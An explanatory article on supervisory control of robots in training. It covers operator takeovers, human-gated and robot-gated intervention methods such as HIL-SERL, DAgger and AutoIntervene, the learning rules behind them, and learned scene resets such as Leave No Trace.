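# Operator override and supervisory control of robots in training

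## What a robot's supervisor does

In supervisory control, a machine acts by itself while a person instructs it, watches it and occasionally steps in. Engineers developed the idea in the 1960s for mechanical arms that would work on the moon or the seabed while their operators stayed behind, and it has since spread to aircraft, chemical plants and power stations. It also applies to training robots. The robot tries a task, fails and tries again, while someone stands by to keep it from breaking things, help when it gets stuck, put the objects back and judge how it did. Training differs from the older uses because the supervision changes the machine. When an operator takes the controls to keep a connector from bending, that movement may also become data from which the robot learns.

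### A training session

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a training system called HIL-SERL. In one task, a robot arm has to pick up the connector of a USB cable lying loose on a table, push it all the way into its slot on a computer motherboard, and let go. The cable seldom lies in the same place twice, and if the gripper catches the connector at a bad angle, the arm has to release it and grasp again.

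Before the arm tries anything on its own, an operator steers it with a SpaceMouse, a knob that can be pushed and twisted in every direction. The operator first collects examples, typically 200 of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes about five minutes. The researchers use these to train a classifier, a program that detects from the camera images whether the plug is in. The operator then demonstrates the whole task 20 to 30 times, and the arm begins to practise.

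From here on, the supervisor has four tasks. The simplest is to stop the arm, for example when it grinds the connector against the edge of the slot. (Stopping is simple for an arm bolted to a table, but less so for a humanoid that falls when its power is cut.) A controller underneath the learned behaviour limits the arm's contact with its surroundings, so the supervisor doesn't have to stop every clumsy attempt.

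The operator can also take over at any moment by pushing the SpaceMouse, which replaces the robot's motion with the operator's. This can last for a few steps or many, after which the robot resumes control, and it may happen several times in one attempt. Luo and colleagues intervened often at first and less as the arm improved.

After the attempt, somebody has to reset the scene by pulling the plug out and laying the cable back on the table. For some tasks the researchers scripted a motion so the robot could do this itself, but for the USB cable they left it to the operator.

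Finally, in this setup the classifier scores the attempt, so the person contributes their judgement beforehand, through the examples used to train it. The classifier is right more than 95% of the time, and the operator may collect more examples where it errs.

After two and a half hours of this, the arm succeeded in every test trial and took 6.7 seconds on average. An arm trained only to copy its operators, with the same amount of human data, succeeded in 26% of trials and took 13.4 seconds. The routine has changed little since. In the *ReF-HIL* (2026) experiments, training on each of five tasks again starts with 20 demonstrations and continues with SpaceMouse corrections while the robot practises.

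### Supervision across a delay

The earliest remote manipulators did not need supervisory control. In the 1940s and 1950s, Raymond Goertz built arms for handling radioactive material from behind a wall, and the operator moved every joint. This kind of control became difficult over long distances. A radio signal takes more than two seconds to travel to the moon and back, so an operator who steers by the screen will keep correcting an error that is already gone.

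Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, put an artificial delay between the handle and the arm. Without instruction, most people made a short move, waited to see the result, and then moved again. Ferrell could predict how long a task would take with a delay from measurements made without one. Remote manipulation was still possible with a delay, though others had supposed it would not be, but the time required grew with the delay and might become intolerably long for a complicated task.

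Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) proposed dealing with the delay in remote control by putting a computer at the far end. The remote unit would make limited decisions of its own under a person's supervision. The person would send a goal instead of a stream of small movements, and the computer would make the fast corrections on the spot.

One of Sheridan's students had tried this a year earlier, on a task much like the USB plug. In *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation* (McCandlish, 1966), the operator looks at a screen showing a block, a pair of fingers and ground with two holes in it, and has to put the block into a narrow hole. Two knobs set the speed of the fingers, and switches open and close them. Three other switches start automatic routines: one grasps and lifts the block, another searches for the hole, and a third lowers the block and releases it.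 While a routine runs, the computer ignores the knobs, but the operator can switch the routine off at any time. McCandlish cautiously concluded that this way of working had some advantages when the task was hard to do by direct control.

This experiment already included all four acts of the plug session. The operator could interrupt a routine and steer by hand. If the fingers crushed the block, the program returned everything to the starting position. McCandlish scored each run by time, fuel and the number of commands sent, a measure of the attention the job demanded. The robot did not learn between runs, so the routine that searched for the hole was no better on the last run than on the first.

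Delay remains one reason for supervisory control. Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues (2016) explain in *Telerobotics* that operators of the Mars rovers, which are minutes away by radio, set the goal of a movement and leave the rover to reach it. Sheridan points out in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* that a local computer also helps where there is no delay, because it can react faster than a person when the robot's arm is about to hit something or drop what it holds.

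### The supervisor's job, and how much of it to hand over

By the 1980s the idea had spread beyond manipulators. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council, takes the word "supervisory" from the management of people. A manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. The simplest example in the report is an elevator operator who sees a passenger coming and presses "door open".

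The report divides the supervisor's work into five functions: planning what the machine should do, instructing it, monitoring it, intervening when necessary, and learning from the experience to plan better next time. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, calls the second function teaching, which suits robots better, and adds a sixth, discovering that the machine has failed or finished. In the plug session, planning covers choosing cameras and deciding what will count as success. Teaching consists of the demonstrations and the examples for the classifier. The operator then monitors and intervenes for a couple of hours, and learns, among other things, which kinds of help benefit the robot.

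This scheme needs two adjustments for a robot in training. First, Sheridan and Hennessy describe intervention mainly as a response to faults and emergencies, or as part of maintenance. Frequent intervention is a bad sign in a power station, but it is expected in the first hour with an untrained arm. Second, their fifth function covers learning by the supervisor, whereas in the plug session the supervisor and the robot both learn, each adapting to the other.

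Monitoring depends on trust. The workshop observed that operators respond to how trustworthy a machine seems, whether or not it deserves that trust. Operators who doubt a machine spend their time checking it, or take the job back. Operators can also rely on a machine too much. The report cites a 1982 experiment in which relative novices handed a task to a computer although they could see that they did it better and faster themselves. Attention also declines when a machine seldom fails.

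How much of a job to hand over is a separate matter. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of unmanned undersea vehicles and their arms, introduced a scale of ten levels between fully manual and fully automatic work. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, later restated it. Three of the levels will do to show how it runs:

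- At level 1 the person does everything. The operator steers the arm from the table to the slot, as in the demonstrations.
- At level 2 the computer offers a full set of alternatives. A screen might show every workable grasp on the connector, and the operator would pick one.
- At level 6 the computer chooses an action and carries it out unless the person objects within a limited time. The arm would hover over the slot, display the motion it was about to make, and proceed after (say) three seconds without a veto.

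At level 10 the machine acts without regard to the person. The training session does not fit any single level. The arm gives no warning before it moves, so the operator can only interrupt a motion that has already begun, and touching the SpaceMouse returns control to level 1 for a few seconds. The scale describes who decides at a given moment and was not designed for sessions in which that changes several times a minute.

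### The terms of robot learning

A policy is the learned rule that turns what a robot senses into its next action. In the plug session, the policy is a neural network that takes in camera images and the arm's position and outputs a small movement. An episode is one attempt at the task, from a starting state to success, failure or a time limit. Reward is a number that measures how well the attempt is going. Luo and colleagues use a sparse reward of 1 when the plug is in and 0 otherwise, with a small deduction for needless use of the gripper.

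Value is the total reward the robot can expect from its present situation onward. Later rewards usually count for less, multiplied by a factor γ (gamma) for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a success two steps away is worth 0.81 and a success ten steps away about 0.35. The value is therefore high when the connector is positioned over the slot, even though the robot has not yet received any reward, and a quick insertion is worth more than a slow one.

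There are two main ways to train a policy. In imitation learning, a program adjusts the policy until it reproduces what a person did in each recorded situation. This uses no reward, and the policy is unlikely to be much better than the person. It may well be worse, since a small error can carry the robot into a situation that no demonstration covered. In reinforcement learning, the robot tries different actions, and the program adjusts the policy towards those that lead to more reward. HIL-SERL combines the two by using human data to help the policy earn more reward, which is how the arm could end up twice as fast as the one trained by imitation.

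Much current work on imitation learning first collects a very large set of demonstrations, then trains the robot with no person present. *Human-Interactive Robot Learning* argues that this has drawn attention away from what a person can contribute while the robot learns. Someone who is present can save the robot a lot of trial and error and prevent the catastrophic failures it would otherwise involve.

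### Learning from what happened and from what could have happened

Many reinforcement learning programs keep an estimate, written Q(s, a), of the value of taking action a in situation s. After each step the program moves the estimate some way towards what the step revealed. Two textbook rules for doing so are Sarsa and Q-learning:

Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)]

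Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the robot's new situation, and α (alpha) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the estimate moves. The rules differ in one term. Sarsa uses the value of a′, the action the robot actually takes next, while Q-learning uses the value of the best available action, whether or not the robot takes it.

Suppose the arm lowers the connector until it touches the rim of the slot, and the estimate for lowering stands at 0.5. From the rim, a gentle wiggle has a value of 0.8 and a hard push 0.2. The arm is still experimenting, and this time it pushes hard. There is no reward yet, so with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9 the new estimates are:

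Sarsa: 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.2 − 0.5) = 0.34

Q-learning: 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5) = 0.61

Sarsa now gives lowering the connector a lower value because a blunder followed it, while Q-learning gives it a higher value because a good move was available. Sarsa is an on-policy method, so it learns the value of the behaviour actually carried out, including blunders. Q-learning is off-policy, so it learns the value of the best behaviour, and can do so from data produced by any behaviour.

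The distinction between on-policy and off-policy learning matters to a supervisor because a correction is an action the robot's policy did not choose. An on-policy learner trained on corrections would mix the person's behavior into its estimate of its own. An off-policy learner can use corrections, along with demonstrations and the robot's own earlier attempts. Luo and colleagues chose an off-policy method partly for this reason. For the gripper, which can only open, close or stay as it is, their program finds the best next command, much as Q-learning does. The arm has too many possible movements to list, so for the arm the program uses what the current policy would do next rather than what the robot or the person did in the recorded data. The distinction also matters for interruptions, because a stop changes what follows an action too.

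### How much each act conveys

A stop conveys less than any other act that responds to the robot's behaviour. At most, it indicates that something was wrong, but not which of the last dozen movements was the mistake. Nor does it indicate the remedy. If the arm was pressing the connector against the rim, it might need to press more softly, shift two millimetres to the left, or let go and start again. The operator may also have stopped the arm for a reason unrelated to its behaviour, such as a colleague's hand on the table. Unless the designers enter the stop into the reward or the training data, its only effect on training is to shorten the episode.

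A takeover conveys the same objection and also supplies an alternative, updated at every step for as long as the person steers. That alternative may not be the best one, since people are slow with a SpaceMouse and their corrections can be awkward. This is a reason to treat corrections as evidence to be weighed against reward, as HIL-SERL does, rather than simply copy them. More help is not always better. In the experience of Luo and colleagues, the policy improved faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore.

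A score ranks what the robot did but doesn't show how to do it better. When the reward is only 1 or 0, the ranking is crude, and the learner needs many episodes to find out which movements earned the 1. Update rules like the two above do this by passing value back from each situation to the one before it. But scoring is easy for the person, since even someone who could never steer a plug into its slot can see whether it is there. Sometimes nobody can steer the robot. In another of the HIL-SERL tasks, the robot flicks a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip, and the researchers judged live corrections impractical. They supplied 30 demonstrations at the start and left the rest to trial and reward. The robot reached 100% success, compared with 8% for imitation alone.

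A reset carries no information about the robot's behaviour, because the operator lays the cable back on the table whether the attempt succeeded or failed. If an attempt takes ten seconds and a manual reset another ten, two and a half hours of training include 450 resets, and the operator spends half the session putting the cable back. The operator also needs to take some care, because the reset determines where the next attempt begins. An arm that always found the cable in the same spot would get no practice at finding it elsewhere.

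## Taking over the controls during training: HIL-SERL and its successors

The operator in the plug session corrects the arm while it practises because a policy trained only to copy demonstrations drifts into situations they don't show, which is where it most needs correction. This ties a person to the robot for hours, whereas recording a few hundred good insertions and training a policy to copy them would be less work.

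### Why copying goes wrong

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell worked out the cost of this drift in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2011). Suppose a policy chooses a wrong action on a fraction ε (epsilon) of steps, measured in the situations its expert gets into, and an attempt lasts T steps. As long as the arm stays on the expert's path, it seldom errs. But a single error can take it off the path, and in the worst case it does the wrong thing at every step from there on. The expected number of bad steps can therefore reach the order of εT². With ε = 0.01 and T = 100 that makes 100, which is the whole attempt. (If the errors fall evenly over the attempt, the sum is only about 50. The bound also has to cover a policy whose one error in a hundred steps is always the first.)

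Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The robot runs its current policy, and an expert records what he would have done in each situation it reached. The program adds these answers to the data, retrains the policy on all of it, and repeats. The policy now has examples from the situations it actually reaches, and the bound falls to the order of εT, which here is one bad step per attempt.

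This result assumes that the expert could recover from a wrong step with limited damage, which is not true when the robot crushes a connector. The error rate ε is also not quite the same in the two bounds, because 1% is easier to reach in the states the expert visits than in those the robot reaches through its own mistakes. Both bounds describe worst cases, and a real robot may do much better than the quadratic one. Still, they explain why a correction during practice can be more useful than another perfect demonstration.

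In DAgger, the expert has to name the right action while the robot performs a different one. This is difficult because people steer by watching the effect of their own hands, and they steer poorly when the arm doesn't respond. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2019) therefore lets the supervisor decide when to take control. The supervisor takes over when the robot seems to be going wrong, steers it back to a good position and lets go. Only the stretches under human control become new training examples. The plug session uses the same method, which is called human-gated takeover.

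Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2023) also used the timing of takeovers in *Robot Learning on the Job*. In their system, Sirius, a robot works under supervision and retrains on the data from that work. They took a stretch without a takeover as a sign that the person trusted the robot, and a takeover as a sign that the person no longer did. Training therefore gives corrections extra weight and largely discounts what the robot did just before each one.

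### What HIL-SERL does with a correction

HG-DAgger and Sirius both imitate, so the person's skill limits the robot's. HIL-SERL keeps the human-gated takeover but learns from it by reinforcement.

Two programs run at the same time. One drives the arm with the latest policy, while the other trains the policy and periodically sends over an improved copy. The training program draws on two stores of recorded steps, a human store and a practice store. Each step records what the robot sensed, the action, the reward and what the robot sensed next. Demonstrations go into the human store before practice begins, and the robot's own steps go only into the practice store. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), which builds on this system, explains that corrections go into both.

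For each update, the program takes half its sample from each store. If the human store holds 2,000 steps and the practice store 20,000, the program is ten times as likely to pick any given step of a demonstration as any given step of the robot's own. A correction is slightly more likely still to be picked, because it is in both stores. An untrained arm hardly ever succeeds, so without the human store the program would spend the first hour training on failures. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, regard this oversampling of rare successes as a key reason why such systems work.

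Once the program has picked a correction, it updates its value estimate as it would for any other step, without favouring the action because a person chose it. If the operator forces the connector in crooked and the attempt fails, the crooked push ends up with a low value. A small extra term in the policy's objective keeps its choices partly random so that it continues to explore.

Some engineering choices shorten the training. The network that processes the camera images has already been trained to recognise everyday objects, so the system doesn't have to learn vision from scratch. Each episode starts with the gripper in a random position, and the program measures movement relative to the gripper instead of the table. For the policy, a change in the gripper's starting position is therefore equivalent to a change in the target's position, so the trained arm can succeed even when somebody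 moves the object halfway through an attempt.

Besides the plug and the Jenga tower, Luo and colleagues had robots flip an object in a pan, pass things from one arm to the other, and assemble an IKEA shelf, a car dashboard and a timing belt, which one arm has to stretch while the other adjusts the tensioner. On almost all the tasks, the robots came close to perfect success after one to two and a half hours of training. On average, they succeeded about twice as often as policies trained by imitation on the same amount of human data, and worked 1.8 times as fast. An earlier version, SERL, used demonstrations without corrections, and Luo and colleagues call the corrections crucial for the harder tasks. Lin and colleagues later ran SERL with no human help during practice on two tasks of their own, moving a ring and folding a towel, and it never succeeded at either.

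Other laboratories have found that HIL-SERL works well but not perfectly, and that it takes a lot of work. When Lin and colleagues ran it on five tasks, it averaged 83.67% success, and the operator was steering for 54% of all training steps, ranging from 39% on the ring task to 77% on the towel task. They were promoting a competing method and may have had less practice with HIL-SERL than the original team. Even so, the 54% figure shows how much of "human-in-the-loop" training can be remote control.

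Some of that work comes from the SpaceMouse. In *PAKT* (Johannsmeier and Narang, 2026), the operator instead moves the arm by hand, a common way to program industrial robots. If the motors simply let the arm move freely, the operator could move it faster than the policy can, and the robot would learn from actions it cannot perform. PAKT's controller therefore turns the force of the operator's push into motion under the same speed and acceleration limits as the policy. It applies these limits before recording the action, so the recorded action is the one that produced the recorded result.

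On four assembly tasks, their system needed 62–86% fewer interventions than the HIL-SERL baseline, and the finished policies took 23–48% less time per attempt. The speed gain came mostly from a better motor controller. With that controller in both conditions, guiding the robot by hand still reduced interventions by 34–64%, but final success and speed were about the same, so hand guidance seems to reduce the operator's work without improving the robot's eventual performance. The size of the reduction is uncertain because one trained operator did all of this and the researchers repeated only one of the four tasks.

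### Corrections in large robot models

HIL-SERL trains a small network for a single task. Companies that want one robot to do many things start from a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. *A VLA That Learns From Experience* (2025), from the company Physical Intelligence, describes RECAP, a method for improving such a model through practice.

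Robots first work under supervision, with people taking over when something goes wrong. Training happens afterwards, on all the data collected. A second network learns to estimate how far the robot is from finishing its task. The program uses these estimates to calculate each action's advantage, which is how much better things went than the network predicted from that situation. It labels each action positive or negative accordingly, but always labels human corrections positive, regardless of their calculated advantage. The main model learns to produce the actions that go with each label, so bad attempts are also useful, as examples of negative actions. When the robot goes back to work, the program always requests positive actions from the model.

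Physical Intelligence tested RECAP on folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso. On the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled the number of successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failures.

The automatic label assumes that the operator acts well. That is reasonable for an arm with a two-fingered gripper, but *ROVE* (2026), a study by the robot maker XPENG and three universities, shows how the assumption fails on a humanoid with dexterous hands. Taking over the humanoid requires two people. A supervisor watches and pauses the robot when failure looks likely. A second person, wearing a motion-capture suit and a headset, moves into roughly the pose in which the robot stopped, and the supervisor then switches control to that person. Even skilled operators begin by hesitating, pulling the hands back or feeling out the robot's posture. A policy trained in the manner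 of HG-DAgger copied this behavior, became hesitant, and did worse on both test tasks than a policy trained on demonstrations alone.

The team split each takeover into an adaptation period, when the operator is still fumbling, and a recovery period, which begins when the operator starts to make headway. The robot loses one point for each step and 500 for a failed attempt. It also loses 500 at the switch from adaptation to recovery. The robot's near-failure and the operator's fumbling lead up to that deduction, so they get low values, but the recovery that follows does not.

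The method's value estimate also leans towards the better outcomes in the data. Suppose one operator loses 20 points recovering from a dropped slice of bread and another loses 100. An ordinary average would value the situation at −60. The optimistic estimate, which gives outcomes above it a weight of 0.9 and those below it a weight of 0.1, is −28. An action then has to do nearly as well as the good recovery to count as an improvement. Over three rounds of practice and correction, success rose from 45.0% to 80.0% at erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread into a toaster. The method also beat RECAP on average, although the two differ in more than their treatment of corrections.

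### What people do when they take over

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) measured how good human corrections are on an ordinary robot arm, in simulation. Eight people, all familiar with steering robots, supervised the arm on three tasks while it trained with HIL-SERL, producing 24 training runs and about 200,000 recorded steps. The study scored every action, human or robot, using the value estimates of an expert policy trained separately for each task.

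In these recordings, people tended to take over after the robot had stopped getting closer to the goal or had lost ground. Its actions just before a takeover were hardly worse than at other times, although earlier simulations of human supervisors mostly assumed that people react to a bad action. Participants had been told to intervene when they judged the robot unsuccessful or too slow, so the finding may partly reflect their instructions. A rule based on stalled progress caught 61% of the interventions in new data, but only 17.5% of its alarms were correct, compared with 11% for a rule based on bad actions and 8% for guessing.

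The corrections were mediocre. The human's action was better than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of cases, and the low end of that range is barely above chance. In 30.1% of takeovers, the arm ended up further from success than when the takeover began. Full demonstrations were better. By the yardstick, a typical demonstrated action left the arm with 1.91 times as many steps to go as the best action would have, compared with 3.16 times as many for a typical correction. This makes sense, since a demonstration starts from a comfortable position, while a correction starts from a bad position the robot has already reached.

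The human interventions may look worse than they were, partly because they were scored against an expert policy that had only one way of doing each task. A person setting up a grasp from the other side would score poorly until the grasp succeeded. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that the fully trained robots often preferred a different approach from their supervisors', such as grasping from the left instead of the right. But a good plan doesn't help the robot learn much more than a bad one if the robot is about to abandon it.

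Q-OIL uses a correction as a hint about where to look. It adds a small bonus to the reward of every step under human control, which encourages the robot to try similar things. The obvious way of doing this would teach the robot to get stuck, because getting stuck brings help and therefore the bonus. Value passes backwards, so with γ = 0.9, a bonus of 0.5 would add 0.45 to the value of the step before the takeover and about 0.41 to the one before that, and those are the steps on which the robot got stuck.

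Q-OIL avoids this with two value estimates. The first ignores the bonus. The second adds the bonus to the current step but takes the value of all later steps from the first, so the bonus cannot spread to earlier steps. The policy follows the second estimate, and the bonus appears less often in the data as takeovers become rare. In a test on a 20-by-20 grid, a learner with a single estimate came to overvalue the squares it had visited and got stuck before reaching the goal, while a learner with two estimates reached it.

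On three tasks with a real arm, Q-OIL's success rate was 10–50% higher than that of competing methods, and it needed almost 30% less human effort. It also improved a large pretrained model's ability to put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket. The model completed this task in 50% of trials after 17 takeovers, while a competing method that copied corrections and also learned from reward never completed it, even after 36. HIL-SERL learned little in the short training runs of these comparisons. This suggests that it needs more data, but is weaker evidence of how well it would perform after longer training.

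The timing of interventions also matters for research, since most methods are first tested with a simulated supervisor. Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked six learning methods with four human supervisors and then with three kinds of simulated supervisor. The simulated supervisor that stepped in when progress stalled produced the same ranking as the humans. The one that reacted to single bad actions made HG-DAgger look better than it did with the humans. Six methods is a small sample, but researchers who test with the wrong kind of simulated supervisor may well choose the wrong method.

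Zhao and colleagues had already tried to tell good corrections from bad ones by their consistency. When they compared 20 demonstrations of hanging up a decorative knot, the operators moved similarly while picking it up but quite differently when the task called for precision. Their method, SiLRI, estimates this spread for every situation and uses it to limit how far the policy may stray from the operators' average movement. The limit is a fixed multiple of the spread, so the policy may stray five times as far where the operators' movements vary by five millimetres as where they vary by one. Where the spread is wide, the policy relies mainly on reward. The training program enforces the limit with a penalty that grows wherever the policy keeps exceeding it.

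SiLRI reached 90% success in at most half the time HIL-SERL took, saving 18 minutes. Its weakness is that it relies on how consistent operators are, which doesn't show how good their actions are. If an operator makes the same mistake every time, the robot will learn to stick to it, and two operators who grasp equally well from opposite sides will look uncertain.

*OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats a correction only as evidence that the person preferred one action to another at that moment. The program stores the human's action with the one the robot was about to take, then nudges the policy towards the first and away from the second. The strength of the nudge depends on the robot's own estimate of how much better the human's action is than what it would do now, so the nudge weakens as the robot improves. However, these estimates are least reliable at the beginning of training,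 when most of the corrections arrive. In the paper's experiments on three tasks, the robot learned faster and needed much less intervention than with earlier methods.

### Letting the robot ask

If people intervene late and let go at the wrong moment, it may be better for a program to decide when they take over. In robot-gated takeover, a program monitors the policy and calls the person. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2022) has the robot request help in situations that are new to it or where it is likely to fail, and sets the thresholds to suit the amount of help available. The person can do something else in the meantime, provided the robot calls at the right times.

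Earlier monitors were often unreliable. In *AutoIntervene*, Tang and Zhi (2026) tested two of them on a pair of robot arms that had to open a box. In ten runs where nothing was wrong, the first monitor raised a false alarm in eight and the second in nine. When the researchers moved the box five centimetres so that the grasp would fail, the first monitor detected the problem in only four of ten runs. It also never returned control to the policy, because it compared the policy's planned movements with the operator's, and these still differed while the operator was fixing the problem.

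AutoIntervene checks each short sequence of movements the policy plans before the arms carry it out. It searches a memory of successful runs for moments when the cameras saw something similar, and compares the planned movements with what the arms did then. Control passes to the operator if, twice in a row, the view or the plan scores as badly as the worst 5% in successful demonstrations. To regain control, the policy must pass a stricter test while running in the background. The gap between the two thresholds keeps control from switching back and forth. In the box test, the program caught all ten failures and raised no false alarms.

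Tang and Zhi then trained policies for seven two-armed tasks, with two rounds of corrections. In one condition the operator decided when to take over and let go, and in the other AutoIntervene did. With manual switching, operators steered for 179.9 seconds per task, and average success rose from 30.9% to 68.6%. With automatic switching, they steered for 122.9 seconds, and it rose to 80.0%. Ten more full demonstrations of each task took about 466 seconds and brought the average only to 56.0%, as expected from the argument about drift.

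The researchers suspect that people keep control too long after a recovery and so fill the data with stretches the robot had already mastered. Manual switching still did slightly better on two of the seven tasks, folding a towel and passing a wooden potato from hand to hand.

In AutoIntervene, a person still makes the corrections. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) automates those too. When it detects a sustained fall in the estimated value, it switches to a recovery policy that the robot learned beforehand. That policy stays fixed while the robot improves, so its corrections can become outdated. The successor by Lin and colleagues, UniIntervene++, learns during practice which of three options should control the robot: the robot's own policy, a controller that steers the arm back towards a successful demonstration, or a program that uses the estimated positions of the objects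 to combine ready-made moves such as "reopen the gripper". Using either of the last two slightly reduces the reward.

If the helpers are good from the start, such a scheduler may always pick them, and the robot's policy then never gets the practice it needs to become good enough to be picked. Lin and colleagues therefore reserve periods in which the policy controls the robot alone, and lengthen them when it performs well. In the ring task, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its success rate rose from zero to 88%.

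Four ways of helping the robot were compared on the same five tasks, with a person ready to step in each time. One of the four, AutoSERL, steers the robot back towards a single recorded demonstration.

| Method | Routine help comes from | Average success | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | a person | 83.67% | 54.03% |
| AutoSERL | a program that follows one demonstration | 73.67% | 14.29% |
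| UniIntervene | a recovery policy learned beforehand | 83.67% | 18.84% |
| UniIntervene++ | a scheduler that learns during practice | 89.67% | 0.77% |

Despite the last figure, the robot needed no less help. Under UniIntervene++, the operator and software together controlled 56% of the training steps, slightly more than the operator's share under HIL-SERL. Nearly all of this help came from software, which somebody had to write. Without the program of ready-made moves, success on the two tasks that Lin and colleagues tested fell to zero. Much of the human labour had moved from the training session to the weeks before it. That is worthwhile for a factory that trains many robots on similar tasks, but it may not be for a task nobody has programmed before.

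### Showing the person what comes next

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, leave the decision to take over with the operator but try to improve it. The operator wears a headset that shows the arm's next one and a half seconds of planned movement as two coloured trails for the tips of the gripper, drawn in the air in front of the arm. The plan refreshes twice a second, and the arm carries it out unless the operator takes over. This is close to level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, at which the machine proceeds unless someone objects, though the operator has little time to object.

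During a takeover, the PHIL system keeps displaying what the policy would do. It pairs each rejected plan with what the operator did from the same position, and training pushes the policy towards the operator's action. Averaged over tasks and amounts of initial data, PHIL's success rate was 70.3%, compared with 44.0% for HG-DAgger. With a large pretrained model, the averages were 76.9% and 57.8%.

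The headset preview improved results on all four tasks only when training also used the rejected plans. Towel folding, for example, went from 36% to 68%. With plain imitation, policies trained on corrections made with the preview did better on two tasks than those trained on ordinary corrections, worse on one and no better on the fourth. This is probably because an early correction contrasts two ways of continuing the task, while a late one contrasts a plan made in the middle of a mistake with a rescue.

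Mixing early and late corrections made PHIL perform worse than using either kind alone, with 0% success on one task, although the same mixture gave HG-DAgger its best results. Nobody has explained the difference, but it means a laboratory can't assume that pooling its corrections will help every method.

### What a watching person notices

A monitor that compares the robot with its past successes detects departures from them, good or bad, so AutoIntervene may well treat a better way of opening the box as a fault. Failures that look like success are harder for it to detect. Tang and Zhi lowered an object so that the grasp would miss while the camera image stayed much the same. The program caught every such failure, but only because it also tracks how far along the task the robot should be. Without that feature it caught three in ten, though a person would see that the gripper was empty.

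UniIntervene++ has a different limitation, in that its scheduler learns from the same task reward that trains the arm, minus a penalty for asking for help. Mo and colleagues describe a robot that has to press a bell from above. Their operator stepped in when the arm strayed towards an unsafe angle, and a policy trained without that guidance began sweeping in sideways near the bell. The reward is 1 whenever the bell rings, so a scheduler that learns only from the reward has no basis for preferring the approach from above. The operator's interventions added a requirement about the angle of approach that was not written into the reward.

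Lin and colleagues keep a person on hand to override the robot when it becomes dangerous, which happens mostly early in training. The person steers on 0.77% of steps, or about one in 130. That figure leaves out the time spent watching in case an override became necessary. Sheridan and Hennessy's workshop had noted four decades earlier that supervisors pay less attention when they seldom have to intervene.

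## Putting the scene back: Leave No Trace and learned resets

Even when software does most of the steering, somebody still has to reset the scene between attempts, for example by pulling the plug out and laying the cable back on the table. A robot that learns by trial and error needs many attempts at the same task, and most attempts end somewhere other than where they began. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot without resets to swing a hanging ball up into a cup. Once it had caught the ball, it earned the most reward by keeping it there, so it stopped practising the catch and failed when the test began with the ball below the cup. Some tasks don't have this problem. In *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021) point out that a simulated cheetah on an endless plain can improve its gait by running on, whereas a fish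 that has to reach a target must move away from it before it can practise again.

Suppose a robot needs 600 attempts of 20 seconds each, and a person takes 15 seconds to reset the scene after each one. The attempts take 3.3 hours and the resets take 2.5. If the robot handles nine resets in ten, the person has 60 left, which take 15 minutes. But if each automatic reset takes 20 seconds, the robot's 540 resets would add three hours to its running time. The person's 15 minutes are also spread over the whole session, so automatic resets free up little useful time unless the person can leave and come back when needed.

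A scripted motion is the simplest automatic reset, but it works only if the objects end up in a predictable place. Engineers can also choose tasks that undo one another. *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) traces this approach to Gupta and colleagues, whose robot practised compatible tasks in turn, so that each could start where the last one ended. Leave No Trace is more general, because the robot learns the reset as well as the task.

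### Learning to undo

Leave No Trace trains two policies that take turns. The forward policy earns reward for doing the task, and the reset policy earns reward for returning the robot and its surroundings to their starting state. Both learn off-policy, so they can share their recorded experience. Han, Levine and Abbeel had trained a reset policy in 2015, but theirs took over only after the forward policy had failed. Eysenbach and colleagues wanted the reset policy to take over before a failure.

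Whenever the forward policy proposes an action a in situation s, the program estimates Q_reset(s, a), the value the reset policy can expect if the robot takes that action. It aborts the attempt if

Q_reset(s, a) < Q_min

where Q_min is a threshold the researchers choose. The robot doesn't carry out the proposed action, and the reset policy takes control. If a successful return earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the value is roughly the probability of getting back. Say an arm is pushing a puck near the edge of a table. It could probably still retrieve the puck after a gentle push (0.7) but probably not after a hard one (0.2), so a threshold of 0.4 allows the first push and blocks the second. As the reset policy gets better at retrieving pucks, these estimates rise and the forward policy can use more of the table.

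If the reset policy fails to return to the starting state within a set number of attempts, the program signals for a manual reset. Allowing more attempts means fewer manual resets, but a robot that really is stuck wastes more time.

Eysenbach and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks: a ball and cup, a peg and hole, a puck on a table, and two with legged robots, one running and one walking along the top of a cliff. They compared it with ordinary training, which resets the scene after every attempt. On the puck task, the robot learned somewhat more slowly but eventually earned the same reward with half the manual resets. The runner needed about a tenth as many and earned a much higher reward, since it spent less time stuck at the bottom of the cliff. When the robot was allowed four reset attempts instead of one, manual resets on the puck task fell by a further factor of 2.5,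 while the reward fell by less than a quarter.

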